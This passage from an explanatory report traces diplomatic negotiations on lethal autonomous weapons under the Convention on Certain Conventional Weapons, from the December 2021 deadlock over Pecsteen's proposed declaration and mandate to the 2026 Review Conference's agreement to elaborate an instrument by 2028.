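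The agreement on limits had more practical value. According to Article 36, there was fairly broad support for restricting how long and over what area a weapon operates, and for requiring users to understand what it will target. Many delegations also stressed the need for a responsible human chain of command. Bruun finds this in both the joint paper by Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States and the one by Austria, Brazil and five other states. These states all accepted that humans must remain accountable, but had not worked out how to divide responsibility between individuals and states when a weapon's use breaks the law.

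After the autumn session, Pecsteen built on these points of agreement in his draft report for December, which kept the two-tier structure, according to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021).

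## The December 2021 deadlock and what followed

Pecsteen circulated his draft report on 22 November, ten days before the Group's final session opened. Most delegations met that month at an informal seminar that France organised, according to Bruun. Reaching Critical Will lists revised drafts dated 6 and 7 December and a final one dated 8 December, the day the session closed.

### Pecsteen's two steps

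Pecsteen suggested that the Review Conference take a gradual approach. States would adopt a political declaration (a joint statement of commitments without legal force) based on the substantive parts of the chair's paper. They would also give the Group a new mandate to work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems". Stop Killer Robots quotes the proposed mandate as one to "negotiate an instrument" from 2022. A mandate to negotiate would have been a large change, because the 2019 mandate did not authorise negotiations.

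The word "instrument" can mean a treaty, but diplomats also use it for documents without legal force. Pecsteen left the choice open and, on 8 December, encouraged delegations to accept "constructive ambiguity", meaning wording that governments could interpret differently for the time being. Austria could have treated the mandate as the start of treaty negotiations, and the United States could have used it to pursue its code of conduct. The word "development" had served the same purpose in the 2019 mandate.

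Opponents of a treaty could still have vetoed whatever the Group negotiated, so the legal risk to them was small. The political risk was greater, because a government that has agreed to negotiate finds it harder to explain why it rejects the result.

### How states replied

India, Turkey and the United States told the Group on 2 December that the declaration was premature as drafted. They thought it went too far and did not use language states had already agreed on, and they wanted to base it on earlier consensus texts such as the guiding principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico answered that a declaration limited to those principles would ignore the progress made since 2019.

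Both sides had a point, because support for the two-tier approach had grown a great deal during the year but was not unanimous. To join a declaration that recorded the new majority view, the minority would have had to endorse commitments it had not accepted.

Delegations also disagreed about what the declaration was for. Some would accept it as the final outcome. The Group of 11 (the Group of 10 until Nigeria joined) regarded it as an interim step towards a treaty. Switzerland did not support a treaty but also argued against stopping at a declaration.

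A broader mandate had wide support. Brazil, Chile and Mexico, the Group of 11, and the African Group (represented by Namibia) wanted it to authorise negotiations on a legally binding instrument. The United States said on 8 December that the mandate should not prejudge the outcome, and Bruun cites it as one of the delegations worried that "instrument" implied a treaty. Russia rejected Pecsteen's proposal entirely and wanted to renew the 2019 mandate. According to Bruun's references, India took the same position.

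The session had started fairly well. Acheson's *Good faith and ambition need apply* (2021) reported that most delegations showed "significant flexibility" during the first two days, as they went through the draft paragraph by paragraph. Palestine complained that many of the governments that called the CCW the only appropriate forum also refused to negotiate there. Treaty supporters also had difficulties with the text. On 6 December, for example, Austria and Cuba were among those who pointed out that "human responsibility" is not a legal term. Delegations suggested "individual criminal responsibility" or "individual accountability" as more accurate.

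### What the Group adopted

Bruun dates the two-step proposal to November but cites the second revision of the draft, so the proposal probably survived until 7 December. This fits with Stop Killer Robots, which says the substance was removed on the last day. The Group dropped the declaration, the mandate to negotiate, and the sections on which weapons to ban and how to keep the rest under human control.

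Those present considered the few remaining paragraphs the absolute minimum. One states that the Group considered various ways to reflect its deliberations but "no consensus was reached". According to Digital Watch, the report also notes that delegations presented different options, including a legally binding instrument and a political declaration. The Group endorsed none of these options and made no recommendation about its future mandate.

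Pecsteen moved the substantive sections into a chairperson's summary, which became an annex to the report. A chair can issue a summary on his own responsibility, so Pecsteen could preserve the text, but nobody could later present it as agreed by states.

At the Review Conference the following week, Russia objected even to references to the summary, Acheson (2021) reported in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate*. UNODA lists the Russian working paper on a chairperson's summary, but the paper's title does not specify which summary it means. Given Russia's view of the 2020 session, the paper is more likely to be about Gjorgjinski's summary, so it is weak evidence of Russia's attitude to the December text.

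### Who was responsible

Accounts differ on which governments were responsible for the failure. Bruun blames the inflexibility of "some delegations" and singles out Russia, whose opposition many delegations considered a significant obstacle. In a chapter of the same title in the next SIPRI Yearbook, Boulanin attributes much of the failure to Russia and a handful of others, "India and Cuba in particular", which opposed most of the draft. Stop Killer Robots accuses a small group of states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia, of using the consensus rule to block any progress towards regulation.

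The lists differ partly because Boulanin was identifying the states that opposed most of the draft, while Stop Killer Robots was more concerned with those that stood in the way of a treaty. For example, Cuba opposed the draft even though it wanted a treaty. The United Kingdom did not want one, but Bruun records no British objection to either of Pecsteen's two steps.

Russia seems most responsible for the loss of the new mandate. It wanted no change at all, whereas the recorded US objection concerned the implications of one word, and different wording might have resolved it. The declaration had more opponents. India, Turkey and the United States had all called it premature, so it would probably have failed even if Russia had given way.

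The SIPRI chapters are more cautious than the campaign's statement, but they are not completely independent of campaigners, because Boulanin cites Bruun's chapter and one of Acheson's editorials on the failed report. The 2021 statements by India, Turkey and the United States are better sourced, because Bruun took them from the UN's audio recordings.

### The Sixth Review Conference

The Review Conference opened five days after the Group finished and had to settle the mandate itself. Delegates negotiated a compromise in closed informal consultations, and a committee discussed the result in public on 16 December. The new mandate required the Group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" and other options for the normative and operational framework. The Group could take the CCW's existing protocols as an example and was to bring in legal, military and technological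 expertise.

The conference adopted this text and gave the Group 10 days of meetings in 2022, half as many as in 2021. Most delegations had wanted 15 or 20. Boulanin describes the mandate as a renewal of the previous one with minor adjustments, which was close to what Russia had asked for. The mandate mentioned neither negotiations nor an instrument, and it kept the word "lethal". Treaty supporters gained only the reference to existing protocols. Since those protocols are binding, a state could propose another without exceeding the mandate.

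Nearly every delegation that spoke on 16 December regretted the lack of ambition, according to Acheson. Austria warned that such a broad mandate risked protracted discussion, and found the argument that something is better than nothing "not very convincing on this issue". Palestine said that delay was not neutral, because it let developers continue before any rules existed. The United States replied that disappointment was not the same as failure, and that multilateralism meant recognising differences and continuing to work until states reached consensus.

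The US argument is less persuasive because only some of the remaining differences, such as how to test these weapons, were about facts that further study could settle. Others, including whether to have a treaty at all, were political choices that governments had already made.

Sixteen states protested jointly about how others had used the consensus rule. Eleven were European (Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland), and the others were Brazil, Chile, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. They said governments that invoke a veto "should do so responsibly and seldom", after exhausting every other option. They named no country, but Boulanin reads the statement as a condemnation of Russia.

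Bruun dates the protest to 8 December, the last day of the Group's session, while Boulanin dates it to 17 December, the last day of the Review Conference. The later date is almost certainly right, since Reaching Critical Will files the document with the conference statements of 17 December, and Bruun's own reference leads to that collection.

Germany and Switzerland were among the signatories, which shows that frustration extended beyond the treaty's supporters. Belgium also signed, although it had taken no part in that year's joint papers on substance.

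### Developments from 2022 to 2026

The Group next met on 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia wanted to postpone the session, partly because sanctions had prevented some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. After two days of argument, the Brazilian chair, Flávio Soares Damico, made the rest of the week's meetings informal, and the Group did not meet formally again until July (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2022).

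States submitted ten written proposals that year, and most kept to the positions of 2021. Eleven members of the Group of 13 drafted a sixth CCW protocol, while the United States and five allies proposed voluntary principles and good practices. France and Germany joined five other European states in a two-tier proposal that did not demand a treaty. The United States became more flexible in one respect, acknowledging that its proposals and the two-tier approach were not necessarily incompatible. Russia, Cuba and, to some extent, India still criticised most of the chair's draft. The Group could agree only to "intensify" its consideration of the proposals in 2023.

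Treaty supporters also turned to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote. Its resolution 78/241 of December 2023 led to a report by the UN Secretary-General, for which governments submitted views. In its reply, the Russian Federation called the CCW the best forum. The Russian Foreign Ministry later objected to a "parallel discussion track" in New York, arguing that the Group already included all the key states developing the technology. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the talks in Geneva, but Russia did not want negotiations there either. The Russian Federation (2024) asked for a "discussion mandate" and repeated that existing law did not need adapting to these weapons.

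In 2023, the CCW parties changed the Group's mandate, directing it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and to report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. The wording restored Pecsteen's term "instrument" and addressed the US objection of December 2021.

The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the Group's final sessions under this mandate, on 2–6 March and 31 August–4 September 2026. He worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as the talks went on (Acheson, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, 2026). On 3 September he told delegates that he had removed one paragraph because some of them rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. An automatic transcript of that day (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*,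 2026) shows how far several governments had moved. Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which had all written papers with the United States in 2021, supported or accepted the revised text, as did France. Austria and Switzerland called it a minimum basis for further work.

The United States and Russia remained opposed. On the last day of the session, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats were unsure whether states would agree on anything. The Group did adopt a report, which Løvold (2026) called "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty.

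The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations. Midway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

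Løvold describes how the majority's proposal for a binding protocol was weakened over the last two days. "Protocol" became "instrument", and at about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November delegates were considering a mandate to negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and by 3.30 a.m. both had been removed. Løvold's account of the closed meeting relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but news agencies confirm the outcome.

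States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The instrument may be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The word "elaborate" comes from the compromise of December 2021, and "instrument" comes from the draft that states rejected that month. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year. Løvold concludes that governments serious about legal rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW.
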